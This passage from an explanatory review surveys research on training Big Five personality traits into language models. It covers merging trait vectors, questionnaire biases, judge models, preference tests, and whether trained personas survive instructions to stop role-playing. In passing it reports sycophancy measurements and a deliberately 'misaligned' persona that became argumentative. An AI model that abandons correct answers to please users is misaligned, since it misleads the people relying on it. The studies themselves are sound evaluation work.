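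A weight change that moves one trait may move others as well. For five directions extracted from its adapters, the 134-adapter project's page *Behaviour* compares how far each direction moves its main trait with how far it moves the other four on average. For "warmth", agreeableness moved ten times as much as the others did. For "fearful withdrawal", the ratio was 1.08, so the main trait moved about as much as the others. These figures come from only 24 prompts and one judging model, and *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both* adds that about 59% of the replies in the project's data broke off mid-sentence at the length limit.

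### Reversing a trait

If a vector contained only extraversion, subtracting it would make a model introverted, and subtracting the low-extraversion vector would make it more outgoing. The last two columns of the table show that subtracting the high vectors lowered all five scores, as expected. But subtracting the low vectors also lowered all five, although the text of *Personality Vector* reports that they rose. Extraversion barely moved, from 2.80 to 2.75, while neuroticism fell from 2.57 to 1.75.

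The vectors do carry some information about direction. For every trait, subtracting the low vector left a higher score than subtracting the high one, by between 0.45 and 1.40 points. As with the habits that students picked up from GLM, each vector may have a part for the trait and a part shared by the high and low versions. Here, the shared part would be whatever all the dialogues have in common. Subtracting either vector would reverse the trait part as intended, but would also remove the shared part.

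The shared part may be a tendency to talk like someone with a life and opinions. BIG5-CHAT consists of human-sounding conversation, so every vector trained on it probably teaches the model to talk this way, and subtracting any of them weakens the tendency. The questionnaire prompt told the model to imagine that it was a real person, but after subtraction its answers included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". A model that denies having feelings will tend to score low on both kindness and anxiety. The researchers give much the same explanation, and they worry that subtraction also harms the model's general ability to hold a conversation.

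Baines and colleagues had more success reversing their adapters. They gave Gemma 3 27B problems that it couldn't solve and measured its frustration over eight turns. The neuroticism amplifier at a scale of −1 had a similar effect to the trained suppressor, and the reversed suppressor behaved like the amplifier. The difference may arise because one teacher wrote both replies in each preference pair, which left less of a shared part for the adapters to pick up. This is only a likely explanation, since neither study applied both kinds of training to the same model. Until someone does, a researcher who wants the opposite of a trait is safer training a suppressor than subtracting an amplifier, at least where the vectors come from plain supervised fine-tuning.

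### Merging all five traits

A personality involves more than one trait, so *Personality Vector* also tests all five at once. With a high and a low vector for each trait, there are 32 possible profiles. The researchers built each profile at four scales, from 0.1 to 0.4 per vector, which made 128 models. They calculated how closely the questionnaire scores followed the intended scales. They also had each model write a 300-word introduction of itself and scored its choice of words.

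Simply adding the vectors gave an average correlation of 0.575 on the questionnaire, well below the 0.9 for single traits. The researchers attribute the drop to overlap between the vectors. When five vectors are each scaled by 0.4 and added, the part specific to each trait has a weight of 0.4, but the part they all share has a weight of 5 × 0.4 = 2. The researchers tried two known methods for reducing this interference.

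DaRE, short for "drop and rescale", sets a random share of each vector's entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. The researchers dropped half of the entries and so doubled the others. Two vectors then both change a given weight only about a quarter of the time. TIES-Merging first removes the smallest entries. It then finds the overall direction of change for each weight and discards the changes that go the other way. If three vectors would change a weight by +0.03, +0.01 and −0.02, it drops the −0.02.

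The table shows the average correlations for these methods and for prompting. The prompts described each profile with phrases such as "very outgoing" or "a bit outgoing". The figures for Qwen 2.5 7B come from the appendix of *Personality Vector*.

| Method | Llama, questionnaire | Llama, word choice | Qwen, questionnaire | Qwen, word choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.834 | 0.289 | 0.883 | 0.364 |
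| Plain addition | 0.575 | 0.180 | 0.548 | 0.192 |
| Addition with DaRE | 0.646 | 0.304 | 0.613 | 0.242 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.103 |
| TIES with DaRE | 0.623 | 0.282 | 0.608 | 0.248 |

On the questionnaire, prompting clearly beat every kind of merging. The squared correlation, which gives the share of variation accounted for, was about 70% for prompting on Llama and 42% for the best merging method. On word choice, merging was slightly ahead for Llama, by 0.304 to 0.289, but not for Qwen, and all the correlations were low. Which prompt is better depends on the measure, since a more detailed prompt raised Llama's questionnaire correlation to 0.888 but lowered its word-choice correlation to 0.194.

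DaRE helped on both models, but it isn't clear that it did so by reducing overlap. It enlarges the entries it keeps, so each vector stays the same on average, including the part it shares with the others. TIES alone barely changed Llama's questionnaire scores and made Qwen's much worse. Perhaps the entries on which the vectors disagree are the ones that distinguish the traits, in which case TIES would be discarding what the researchers wanted to keep.

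Some of the drop from 0.9 to 0.575 may also come from the narrower range of scales rather than from interference. The single-trait experiments used scales up to 2.0, and this one stopped at 0.4. Correlations tend to shrink when the intended values lie closer together, because the same amount of noise is then larger relative to the differences between them. Separating the two explanations would require recalculating the single-trait correlations using only scales up to 0.4.

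Directions in activations may be easier to combine. *PERSONA* reports that its trait directions are roughly perpendicular, so adding one should disturb the others less.

### Whether mixtures add up

A correlation shows whether scores rise and fall with the scales, but not whether the effect of combining two traits equals the sum of their separate effects. Two projects appear to disagree on this narrower question.

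*Persona Cartography* reports that adapters combine "approximately additively". When Baines and colleagues applied a conscientiousness suppressor and an extraversion amplifier to Llama 3.1 8B together, conscientiousness was close to its level with the suppressor alone, and extraversion was close to its level with the amplifier alone. The effects on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict. The researchers also combined openness and neuroticism amplifiers at a range of positive and negative scales, and could change the two traits relatively independently.

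The 134-adapter project tested the same idea with an explicit formula. It built an axis for each of the five factors from its adjective adapters, and changed the weights of Qwen3.5-4B along one axis or a mixture of them. A judging model then scored the replies on all five traits. If $d_A$ is the change in the five scores along one axis and $d_B$ the change along another, the departure from additivity is

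$$r = d_{A+B} - (d_A + d_B).$$

*Additivity of the Big Five steering axes* reports results for ten mixtures at four strengths each. The median departure from the predicted effect was 53% of that effect, about 2.5 times what noise in the judge's scores would produce. The project concluded that the coordinates "do not compose".

Much of the disagreement comes from what the two groups measured. The project's formula counts errors on all five traits, while Baines and colleagues report success on the two traits they were trying to change. They too found the result hard to predict on the other three.

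The 53% may also be too high. The project scaled every mixture down to the size of a single axis to avoid comparing large changes with small ones. For a mixture of two, this means multiplying each axis by $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. A perfectly additive model would then show 0.71 of $d_A + d_B$, and the formula would wrongly record a departure of 29%. The published formula doesn't correct for this. If the project's code doesn't either, part of the 53% is an artefact of the calculation.

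The pattern across strengths also casts some doubt on curvature as the explanation. The bracketed terms in the approximation grow with the square of the scale, so the departure should become a larger share of the prediction when the strength doubles. That share instead gets smaller in 15 of the 20 cases where the project's figures allow the comparison. This would be expected if noise caused much of the departure, because noise matters most when the predicted effect is small.

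The clearest failure is the mixture that raises extraversion and lowers conscientiousness. When the strength doubled, its departure from the prediction grew from 55% to 121% of the predicted effect. In the reverse direction, it grew from 118% to 146%. The project took this as a sign that traits combine worst when one is raised and the other lowered, but it tested only two such mixtures. The other, which raised agreeableness and lowered intellect, departed from the prediction by 47% to 72%, no worse than several mixtures that raised both traits. The largest departure, 184%, came from raising agreeableness and conscientiousness together.

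The mixture that failed here worked for Baines and colleagues, so the two results may really conflict. However, Baines and colleagues used a suppressor trained on a description of low conscientiousness, while the project subtracted an axis it had built from adjectives, and the two models also differ. Together, the results suggest that someone who adds two adapters to get an outgoing, disorganised assistant will probably get both traits in roughly the intended amounts, but can't know beforehand how kind or anxious the assistant will be.

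### How large the scales can get

In both published studies, performance tended to fall once the scales added up to more than about 2. *Personality Vector* tested how well its models still followed instructions. A single vector did no noticeable damage at any scale up to 2.0. With five vectors, performance dropped once the total exceeded 2.0, so the paper limited each one to 0.4. It tested five-vector merges only up to 0.5 per vector, a total of 2.5, so the drop could begin anywhere between 2.0 and 2.5.

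Baines and colleagues applied five adapters to Llama 3.1 8B at random scales and gave the resulting models a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Combined scales up to around 2 probably did little damage. Damage became much more likely above that, although it depended on the adapters, and larger models seemed to tolerate larger scales. In the 134-adapter project, Qwen3.5-4B repeated itself word for word on most prompts when the change was about twice the size of one adapter.

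The figure of 2 is a rule of thumb, because the sum of the scales doesn't measure how far the weights have moved. Adding five equally long vectors at right angles to each other, each at a scale of 0.4, would move the weights only $0.4 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 0.9$ times the length of one vector. The vectors in *Personality Vector* overlap, so they move the weights further, about 1.3 lengths if every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3. A single vector at a scale of 2.0 moves the weights further than either of these merges and did no noticeable harm. Distance alone therefore can't explain why performance drops, and the mixture itself seems to matter. Each new mixture is therefore worth testing before use, even when its scales add up to less than 2.

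### Moving a trait to another model

A vector from one model can work in another if both descend from the same starting model, because each entry then refers to the same weight. *Personality Vector* tests this on several relatives of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through further training for other purposes. If $u$ is the change that this other training made, the merged model is

$$\theta_0 + 0.6u + 1.4v.$$

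So the "Korean" model with a new trait has only 60% of its Korean training, and the trait is stronger than in the model that first learned it. (The two scales add up to exactly 2.)

*Personality Vector* started with models trained to play particular people. Its Beethoven scored 2.4 for extraversion before the high-extraversion vector was added and 3.9 after. The original model called himself shy and recalled feeling isolated as a child, whereas the merged model replied, "Shy? Me? I am not shy", and declared himself a genius. The character survived, but it also affected how the trait appeared. In an example from the appendix, a Voldemort with reduced conscientiousness announces that plans are for the weak and then boasts about his ability to execute, which sounds more like arrogance than disorganisation.

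Vectors trained on English dialogues also worked in Korean and Chinese models, moving the score in the intended direction in 18 of 20 cases. In the two exceptions, the high-conscientiousness vector lowered the Korean model's conscientiousness from 4.00 to 3.38, and the low-neuroticism vector raised the Chinese model's neuroticism from 1.43 to 2.00. The Korean model also became slightly worse at following instructions. Success across languages suggests that the vectors contain more than a set of English phrases, though it doesn't show how much more.

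In the last of these tests, the researchers added vectors to the language part of a model that also processes images, and asked it how pictures made it feel. They used photographs that people with known Big Five scores had liked on Flickr, and ten human raters compared the replies of the high-trait and low-trait models. The raters generally found that the model with the matching personality described a picture more favourably. In one example, the high-conscientiousness model described a man diligently tending a tree and wrote about responsibility and duty, while the low-conscientiousness model mentioned his worn-out clothes and said it felt melancholic. The model's general image understanding declined slightly.

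All of these models had already been through chat training. Baines and colleagues asked how much of that training a trait needs, by blending the weights of a base model with those of its chat version:

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda(\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The adapters were trained on the chat version, where $\lambda = 1$, but they still worked at $\lambda = 0.25$, when the model had only a quarter of the change that makes it an assistant. Their effect weakened closer to the base model. The adapters may need something that chat training provides, but the test itself may also have failed, because it relied partly on multiple-choice questions, which base models often don't answer properly.

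## Measuring whether the personality changed

The multiple-choice questions may be why the adapters of Baines and colleagues seemed to lose their effect close to the base model. The same doubt applies to every trait score, since nobody can observe a trait directly. Researchers have to ask the model about itself, get another model to score its replies, count its words, or make it choose between traits and see which one it acts out. These methods sometimes give different results for the same model.

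### Questionnaires

The questionnaire scores in *Personality Vector* came from the Big Five Inventory (BFI), which was written for people. They rate 44 short self-descriptions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing with "is talkative" raises the extraversion score, but agreeing with "tends to be quiet" should lower it, so a rating of $x$ on that item counts as $6 - x$. The BFI has 16 reversed items like this one and 28 forward items, which count as rated.

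A questionnaire is easy to run and gives scores that researchers can compare with human ones. But it relies on self-report, which models can be poor at giving. *Personality Vector* therefore put the items to its models as an interview, had a GPT model rate the answers, and checked those ratings against human judgements.

Baines and colleagues used TRAIT, a multiple-choice questionnaire that a program can score without a judge. TRAIT only works if the model can answer multiple-choice questions, which their 1928 correspondent could not do.

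In the introspection stage of training, a student model writes thousands of texts about its own character and then learns from them. Giving it a questionnaire about its character afterwards comes close to testing it on its training material. A high agreeableness score would show that the model learned to describe itself as agreeable, but its behaviour would still need a separate test.

### The yes-saying problem

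People tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gives the example that "Is the weather good?" and "Is the weather good or bad?" can get different answers. A model with the same habit would agree both that it is talkative and that it is quiet.

The 134-adapter project gave the BFI to Qwen3.5-4B before applying any adapter. According to *Behaviour*, the model's average rating was 4.64 on the forward items and 2.88 on the reversed ones. Its raw mean was therefore

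$$\frac{28 \times 4.64 + 16 \times 2.88}{44} = 4.00.$$

The model's score of 2.88 on the reversed items becomes 3.12 after reverse-scoring. Its score on the forward items was 4.64, although the two sets measure the same traits and should give similar scores.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, provide formulas for separating the two influences. If $F$ and $R$ are the average raw ratings on forward and reversed items, and 3 is the midpoint of the scale, then

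$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - 3.$$

For Qwen, the trait part is 3.88 and the bias is 0.76, so the model rated each item about three-quarters of a point too high. The 3.88 combines all five traits and isn't a score for any one of them. The project treats a raw mean of 3.0 as neutral, which slightly overstates the yes-saying. Because the BFI has more forward items than reversed ones, a model with a trait part of 3.88 and no bias would have a raw mean of 3.24. Yes-saying adds the other 0.76, which brings Qwen's raw mean to 4.00.

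Reverse-scoring cancels the bias only when a trait has as many reversed items as forward ones. Openness has eight forward items and two reversed ones, so a bias of 0.76 raises its score by $0.76 \times (8-2)/10 = 0.46$. Agreeableness has five forward items and four reversed ones, so its score rises by only 0.08. An adapter that only made a model agree with everything would therefore appear to make it more open.

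Meyer and colleagues looked for this bias in 56 chat models, using a 300-item questionnaire with nearly equal numbers of forward and reversed items. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", so across many people one average falls as the other rises. A yes-sayer raises both. In their model of the answers, the covariance of the two averages equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait:

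$$\text{Cov}(F, R) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2.$$

A negative correlation therefore means that traits explain more of the differences than bias does, and a positive one means the reverse. For the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models. Meyer and colleagues estimate that bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five of the models gave every item the same rating.

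Among open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones were slightly less biased, but the difference wasn't significant. The ten proprietary models did better, though not as well as people. Some models tended to disagree, so eagerness to please can't fully explain the bias.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a test framework, developed by a group led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind, as scientifically validated for use on chatbots. The group studied 18 models and found personality scores reliable and valid for some of them under particular prompts, with better evidence for larger and instruction-tuned models. However, psychologists often judge reliability by whether answers to the items for a trait are consistent, and a model that says yes to everything will give perfectly consistent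 answers to items where "yes" indicates the trait. These reliability figures therefore mean little for a model unless the questionnaire balances such items with ones where "yes" indicates the opposite.

The estimate of 81% to 90% may not carry over to trained personalities, because it concerns differences between released models, which companies have all trained towards roughly the same helpful assistant. If the real differences between those models are small, bias will make up much of the measured difference. A deliberately trained personality can differ from the original by far more. A model that answered 5 to every BFI item would score 3.22 for agreeableness, and one that answered 1 every time would score 2.78. Uniform answers therefore can't explain how training for low agreeableness brought Llama down to 1.33. They could explain its low-openness score of 2.06, because the range for openness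 is much wider, from 1.8 to 4.2. The interview format matters here because Llama wasn't simply picking numbers.

### Option order, language and position in the survey

In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) gave about a thousand items to several older models, then repeated the test with the answer options in reverse order. The neuroticism score of GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, fell from 3.60 to 2.38. On each of the five traits, its two scores add up to almost exactly 6, as they would if the model always chose the first option regardless of its content. Its scores in each order would then depend only on the share of items for which agreement raises the trait score.

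These models had only been pretrained, so the result is mainly of historical interest. But running every item in both orders takes little extra work, and a trained personality that depends on the order isn't worth reporting.

Scores also vary with the language of the questionnaire. Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages* covers a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, in which researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots a 60-statement version of the inventory. They ran it 30 times each in English and Mandarin. The chatbots described themselves fairly consistently within a language, but their scores shifted between the two. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, came out as more conscientious and less prone to negative emotion in Mandarin. The researchers could not tell whether the language itself,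 the training data, the design of the models or the way the models understood the translated statements caused the shift.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated tests produced profiles with stable information about which model was answering, but that identifying a model from its profile worked less well across languages than within one. This matters for the Korean results in *Personality Vector*, which used a Korean version of the BFI. Comparing the Korean model's scores before and after merging is reasonable, but a difference between its scores and the English model's could come from the questionnaire.

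An item's position in a questionnaire can also affect a model's answers. Science News' *Are AI chatbot ‘personalities’ in the eye of the beholder?* reports that GPT-4's profile resembled the human average when it rated a single statement, but began to change dramatically about five questions into a 100-question survey. One explanation is that models learn from human text to answer in ways that make them likeable, and do so once it is clear that they are taking a personality test. Meyer and colleagues avoided the problem by presenting every item in a new conversation.

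### Self-report against behaviour

A model could answer a perfectly balanced questionnaire consistently and still behave differently. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on twelve chat models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control, then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game that measures risk-taking, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, having been told that some would lose them points. They also paired names from different social groups with good or bad words, stated their confidence in factual answers, and resolved moral dilemmas. To measure sycophancy, the researchers repeated each dilemma with a user's opposing opinion placed before it and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

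About 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, that is well above what chance would produce, so the self-reports may have had some relation to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant associations ran in the direction found in people, and guessing would give 50%, so knowing how a trait relates to behaviour in people was little help in predicting how it would in the models.

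Han and colleagues then used prompts to give the models personas. An instruction to be agreeable strongly raised self-reported agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95), but its effect on sycophancy (0.03) was indistinguishable from zero.

These were prompted personas, so the result doesn't directly apply to characters trained into the weights. The neuroticism adapters of Baines and colleagues, the one trained example described so far, did better because they changed how frustrated a model became over unsolvable problems, roughly as the label would suggest. The standard itself is also questionable, since a model might have consistent dispositions that are connected differently from human ones, and would then fail this test while being entirely predictable.

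In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared eight open-weight models' questionnaire ratings with the probabilities the models gave to text expressing particular values or personality traits. This comparison doesn't depend on human patterns of behaviour. They concluded that the questionnaires misrepresent the models.

The 134-adapter project tested trained personalities more directly. It gave the BFI to models carrying each of 100 adapters and compared the results with scores from a judge that had read the models' ordinary replies without knowing which adapter was in use. *Behaviour* reports mostly weak correlations.

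| Trait | Correlation between questionnaire and judge |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.32 |
| Openness | 0.04 |
| Agreeableness | −0.15 |
| Neuroticism, against judged emotional stability | −0.23 |

The minus sign in the last row is expected, because emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism. The minus sign for agreeableness is unexpected, but the figure is too small to distinguish from zero. The model rated its agreeableness above 0.9 out of 1 whether the adapter was trained towards agreeable or disagreeable adjectives. With scores this close to the maximum, the questionnaire had little chance of separating the two groups of adapters.

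By contrast, all ten of Baines and colleagues' Llama adapters changed both the TRAIT scores and the judge's scores. Introspection training may explain some of the difference. Their adapters had been through both training stages, while the 134-adapter project made this comparison with first-stage adapters, which had learned to behave in a certain way but had never written about themselves. If that is the reason, a questionnaire detects a trained personality best when the training has included self-description, and a change in its scores is weaker evidence about behaviour than it seems.

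### Judges and word counts

A judge is a language model that reads a reply and a description of the trait, then returns a score. Baines and colleagues used a scale from −4 to 4, on which the original Llama scored 2 for openness. In the 134-adapter project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored replies from 1 to 7 on all five traits.

Judges capture what questionnaires miss because they assess replies to ordinary requests. But they are also sensitive to things unrelated to the trait, and may, for example, favour whichever of two replies comes first. In their coherence test, Maiya and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same. That removes the bias but also many of the close cases, so a win rate of 89% among the remaining pairs probably overstates how often a reader would notice a difference.

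A subtler problem is that a judge's scores depend on how it interprets each trait. Suppose an adapter makes a model apologise more. The judge may count the apologies as both neuroticism and agreeableness, because both fit. An experimenter would then report that the adapter had changed two traits, when part of the overlap came from how the judge interpreted a single habit. This could explain some of the unwanted side effects of scaling one trait, and a second judge that interprets traits the same way wouldn't reveal the problem.

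Word counts don't require a judging model, so the results can't depend on that model's preferences. *Personality Vector* analysed self-introductions with LIWC-22, a program that counts how many of a text's words belong to categories such as emotion or social life. For each trait, the paper combined the categories that research on people had linked to it. Anyone who runs the same text through the program gets the same result.

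Counting words is a crude measure, because it treats "happy" much the same whether or not "not" comes before it, and it can't detect sarcasm. In the five-trait merges, the best method's correlation for neuroticism was 0.56 on the questionnaire but only 0.17 on word use. Some of this gap may come from the crude counting. The rest could mean that a model can give anxious answers to questions about anxiety without writing anxiously about anything else. The words counted also come from a self-introduction, so this is still partly a measure of self-report.

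### Revealed preferences

Maiya and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't rely on a model's claims about itself and could detect changes they hadn't thought to look for. They listed about 150 single-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". For each trial, they drew two at random and instructed the model, in its system prompt, to choose one and adopt it for the whole conversation without revealing its choice. The model then answered a real user's message from WildChat, a public collection. A judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the reply and judged which trait the model had chosen.

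They collected 25,000 such judgements for each model and persona. With 150 traits there are 11,175 possible pairs, so each pair came up only about twice, but each trait took part in some 330 trials. To turn the results into a ranking, the researchers used Elo scores, which were invented for rating chess players. In the standard form, if trait $A$ has the score $R_A$ and trait $B$ has $R_B$, the expected chance that the model picks $A$ is

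$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Say that "supportive" has a score of 1,100 and "pedantic" has 900. The exponent is $-200/400 = -0.5$, and $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.32, so the chance of "supportive" is $1/1.32$, or about 76%. After each trial the scores move according to how surprising the result was:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S - P).$$

$S$ is 1 if the model picked $A$ and 0 if it didn't. $B$'s rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With $K = 32$, a common value in chess, "supportive" would gain about 8 points if the model picked it, as expected, and lose about 24 if it didn't.

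The test detected differences that a five-trait questionnaire would probably miss. The flourishing and loving constitutions both made Llama less likely to choose traits such as arrogance, but the flourishing version shifted towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while the loving one became more contemplative and gentle. The misaligned version instead became more argumentative and less remorseful.

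Maiya and colleagues take the falling scores as a sign that a model learns the spirit of its constitution, since the constitutions only describe what the assistant should be like. But a trait can only gain points that other traits lose, so some scores had to fall when others rose. The better evidence is that the losses were largest for traits that a reader would call opposites of the ones that rose, when they could have been spread evenly over all the other traits.

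Training on the loving constitution made the three students' preferences more alike. Before training, they differed somewhat: Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more often colloquial, and Gemma excitable and even anxious. The researchers compared the models' rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The average over the three pairs of models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after.

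So the same recipe brought three models from different companies to nearly the same order of preference, and each model's starting point made much less difference than before. This is good evidence that the training affected preferences far beyond the ten or so statements in the constitution. It doesn't show that the new preferences would last, or that the three models became equally loving, because a ranking ignores how far apart the scores are.

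The increase may also be somewhat exaggerated. By a rough calculation, chance alone gives each score an error of about 20 points. Training spread the scores out, which made traits less likely to swap places by chance. Some of the disagreement before training may therefore have been noise among traits to which the models were nearly indifferent. Running the test twice on the same untrained model would show how much disagreement noise alone produces.

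The loving constitution's contribution is also unclear, because all three students learned from GLM's replies and GLM judged all three. Training a copy with GLM as the teacher but a neutral constitution would show how much of the convergence comes from sharing a teacher.

The test is also limited because it forces a choice between two traits that the experimenter supplies. A model that picks "supportive" over "pedantic" three times out of four may show neither when it isn't asked to choose. The test also mixes preference with ability, since a model that tries to be cryptic and fails will probably be recorded as having chosen the other trait. One of the three versions of the prompt helps separate the two by telling the model to choose at random. A model that obeyed should have nearly equal scores for all traits, so large differences would point to ability, to the judge, or to a failure to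 choose randomly. *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* objects more generally that pairwise tests assume a model has one coherent set of preferences to reveal, although its training text came from people with very different values.

### When the teacher is also the judge

*Open Character Training* used GLM 4.5 Air as both teacher and judge. Suppose GLM calls the user "dear friend" when it plays a loving assistant. The students will learn to say "dear friend", and GLM will rate this as loving, so the scores would rise even if people found the habit irritating. The higher scores would show that training passed GLM's version of the label on to the students.

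The preference test is partly protected from circularity because its judge saw only a reply and two trait words, and most of the trait words in the test had nothing to do with the constitution. The judge therefore wasn't simply checking whether the model had learned what the judge had taught it. The coherence test is more vulnerable to bias, because a judge may well prefer text that resembles its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their model-based measures may be biased and circular, and suggest using human raters and other judges.

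The easiest improvement is to use a different company's model as judge. The 134-adapter project used GLM as teacher and Claude as judge, although a closely related Claude model had written the character descriptions for 34 of the labels. Baines and colleagues went further and calibrated their judge against a human-validated panel, so their scores don't rest only on models teaching and grading each other. If people and the judge agree about which replies are anxious, then a rise in the neuroticism score probably means that people would notice more anxiety. However, an adapter at double strength can produce writing unlike anything in the calibration set, and agreement on ordinary replies doesn't guarantee agreement on that writing.

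### Reading a trait from activations

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* proposes to avoid much of the trouble with wording by measuring traits inside the model. Its method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), starts by running the same questions under three prompts: one that encourages the trait, one that discourages it and one that is neutral. For each, the researchers average the model's activations. They then work out how far the neutral average lies along the line from the discouraged one to the encouraged one. If $v_p$ is the step from the discouraged average to the encouraged one, and $v_n$ is the step from the discouraged average to the neutral one, that fraction is

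$$c = \frac{v_n \cdot v_p}{v_p \cdot v_p},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A judge scores the encouraged and discouraged replies from 0 to 100, and the final score is

$$s_{\text{neg}} + c\,(s_{\text{pos}} - s_{\text{neg}}).$$

If the judge gives the discouraged replies 10 and the encouraged ones 90, and the neutral activations lie 40% of the way from the discouraged activations to the encouraged ones, the model scores 42.

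PVNI's results vary much less with the wording of the test than those of the other methods. The researchers reworded each test ten times and measured the spread of the results. For Qwen 2.5 7B's extraversion score, the standard deviation was 2.5 points with PVNI, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 on two questionnaires and 15.3 when a judge scored open-ended replies.

But a steady measurement can still be wrong. The same four methods gave that model average extraversion scores of 47.5, 66.7, 58.8 and 42.9, and nobody knows the true figure. PVNI still needs a judge to score the two ends of the line, so the judge's biases affect the result. It also assumes that neutral behaviour lies roughly on a straight line between two kinds of acting. It requires access to the model's activations, so it works on open-weight models but not closed ones.

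The published tests of PVNI used released models, but training a personality into a model may change the two ends of the line as well as the neutral point. For example, a model trained to be outgoing might stay fairly outgoing even when told to be shy. Researchers could measure the trained model against the original model's line or draw a new one, and the two choices could produce different estimates of how much it had changed.

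### A minimum set of measurements

Anyone claiming that training made a model more agreeable should test at least three versions of it: the original, the trained version, and a control trained the same way but without the target trait. All three should get the same prompts in the same language, with several samples for each, so that differences between versions can be compared with differences between repeated runs of the same version.

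A questionnaire is worth including if it has equal numbers of forward and reversed items for each trait. Each item needs to be asked in a fresh conversation, with the options in both orders. Reporting the forward and reversed averages separately lets readers calculate the model's bias toward agreeing.

The main evidence should come from ordinary replies to prompts that weren't in the training data. A judge unrelated to the teacher should score the replies on all five traits without knowing which copy wrote each one, and people should rate a sample that includes the most extreme replies. For an archetype such as "loving", the preference test is also useful, because five scales can't capture everything the label might have changed.

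Finally, the tests should include at least one task that a program can score by counting, such as how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, or how many cards it turns over. The researchers should write down beforehand whether they expect the trained copy's count to rise or fall. If only the questionnaire answers change, the training has altered how the model describes itself. If the control copy changes just as much, the change comes from the training procedure rather than the personality it was meant to instil.

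## Testing whether the new character holds

Most of the measurements described so far test a trained character in easy conditions, with a short prompt and nobody trying to change the model's behaviour. Instructions to stop acting, long conversations and further training are harder tests.

### Instructions to drop the act

Maiya and colleagues had each of their trained copies answer 500 prompts that they hadn't used in training. They then ran the same prompts eight more times, each time with a different sentence added at the end. One sentence was "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." Another was an instruction to reply in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. Across eleven personas, these eight runs produced 44,000 replies for each model and method.

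A classifier read the replies. It was a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to guess which of the eleven personas a reply came from, using replies to the unaltered prompts. If the poetic copy still sounds poetic after being told to stop, the classifier will recognise it, but if the copy goes back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, the classifier has little to go on. The researchers scored the classifier's guesses with F1, which combines two shares:

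$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For the poetic persona, $P$ is the share of replies labelled "poetic" that came from the poetic copy, and $R$ is the share of the poetic copy's replies that got that label. If $P$ is 0.9 and $R$ is 0.6, F1 is 0.72.

The researchers compared four ways of producing each persona: a system prompt containing the constitution, activation steering, the DPO stage of training alone, and the full training with introspection. With system prompts, the added sentences often turned the model back into the generic assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The two training methods had the highest average scores across the three models, and the full training beat DPO alone.

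Maiya and colleagues interpret this as a difference in "depth", meaning how deeply a trait is learned rather than where it sits in the network. They compare role-play to an actor's performance on stage and a deeply learned trait to the actor's behaviour at home. Training that reaches this depth changes what the model treats as normal behaviour for the assistant, so telling the model to stop acting will not restore the assistant's earlier behaviour.

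Activation steering complicates this interpretation. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't change what the model treats as normal. Steered Llama and Gemma still mostly kept their characters, because the researchers added the steering vector whatever the prompt was. A good score can therefore come from a constant intervention as well as from a change in what the model treats as normal. An adapter also acts on every token, so its good score could have either cause.

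The eight sentences also contain two different kinds of instruction. About half are instructions to be the model's normal or real self, such as "Only respond in a way that feels most like you." A copy whose normal manner is now sarcastic can obey that sentence and stay sarcastic. The others are requests for a neutral style or for the ordinary assistant. A copy that stays sarcastic after one of those is failing to follow an instruction, but this also counts as robustness in the averaged score. Separate scores would be more informative. If a copy kept its character only when told to be itself, users could still switch off its new default, which is probably what a developer wants. If it also kept its character after the other requests, it might have lost some of its ability to change its manner.

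The classifier had to assign every reply to one of the eleven personas, with no option for "ordinary assistant". It could therefore score well by picking up faint traces of a persona, such as a single leftover metaphor, that a reader wouldn't count as staying in character.

### An earlier reply in the wrong voice

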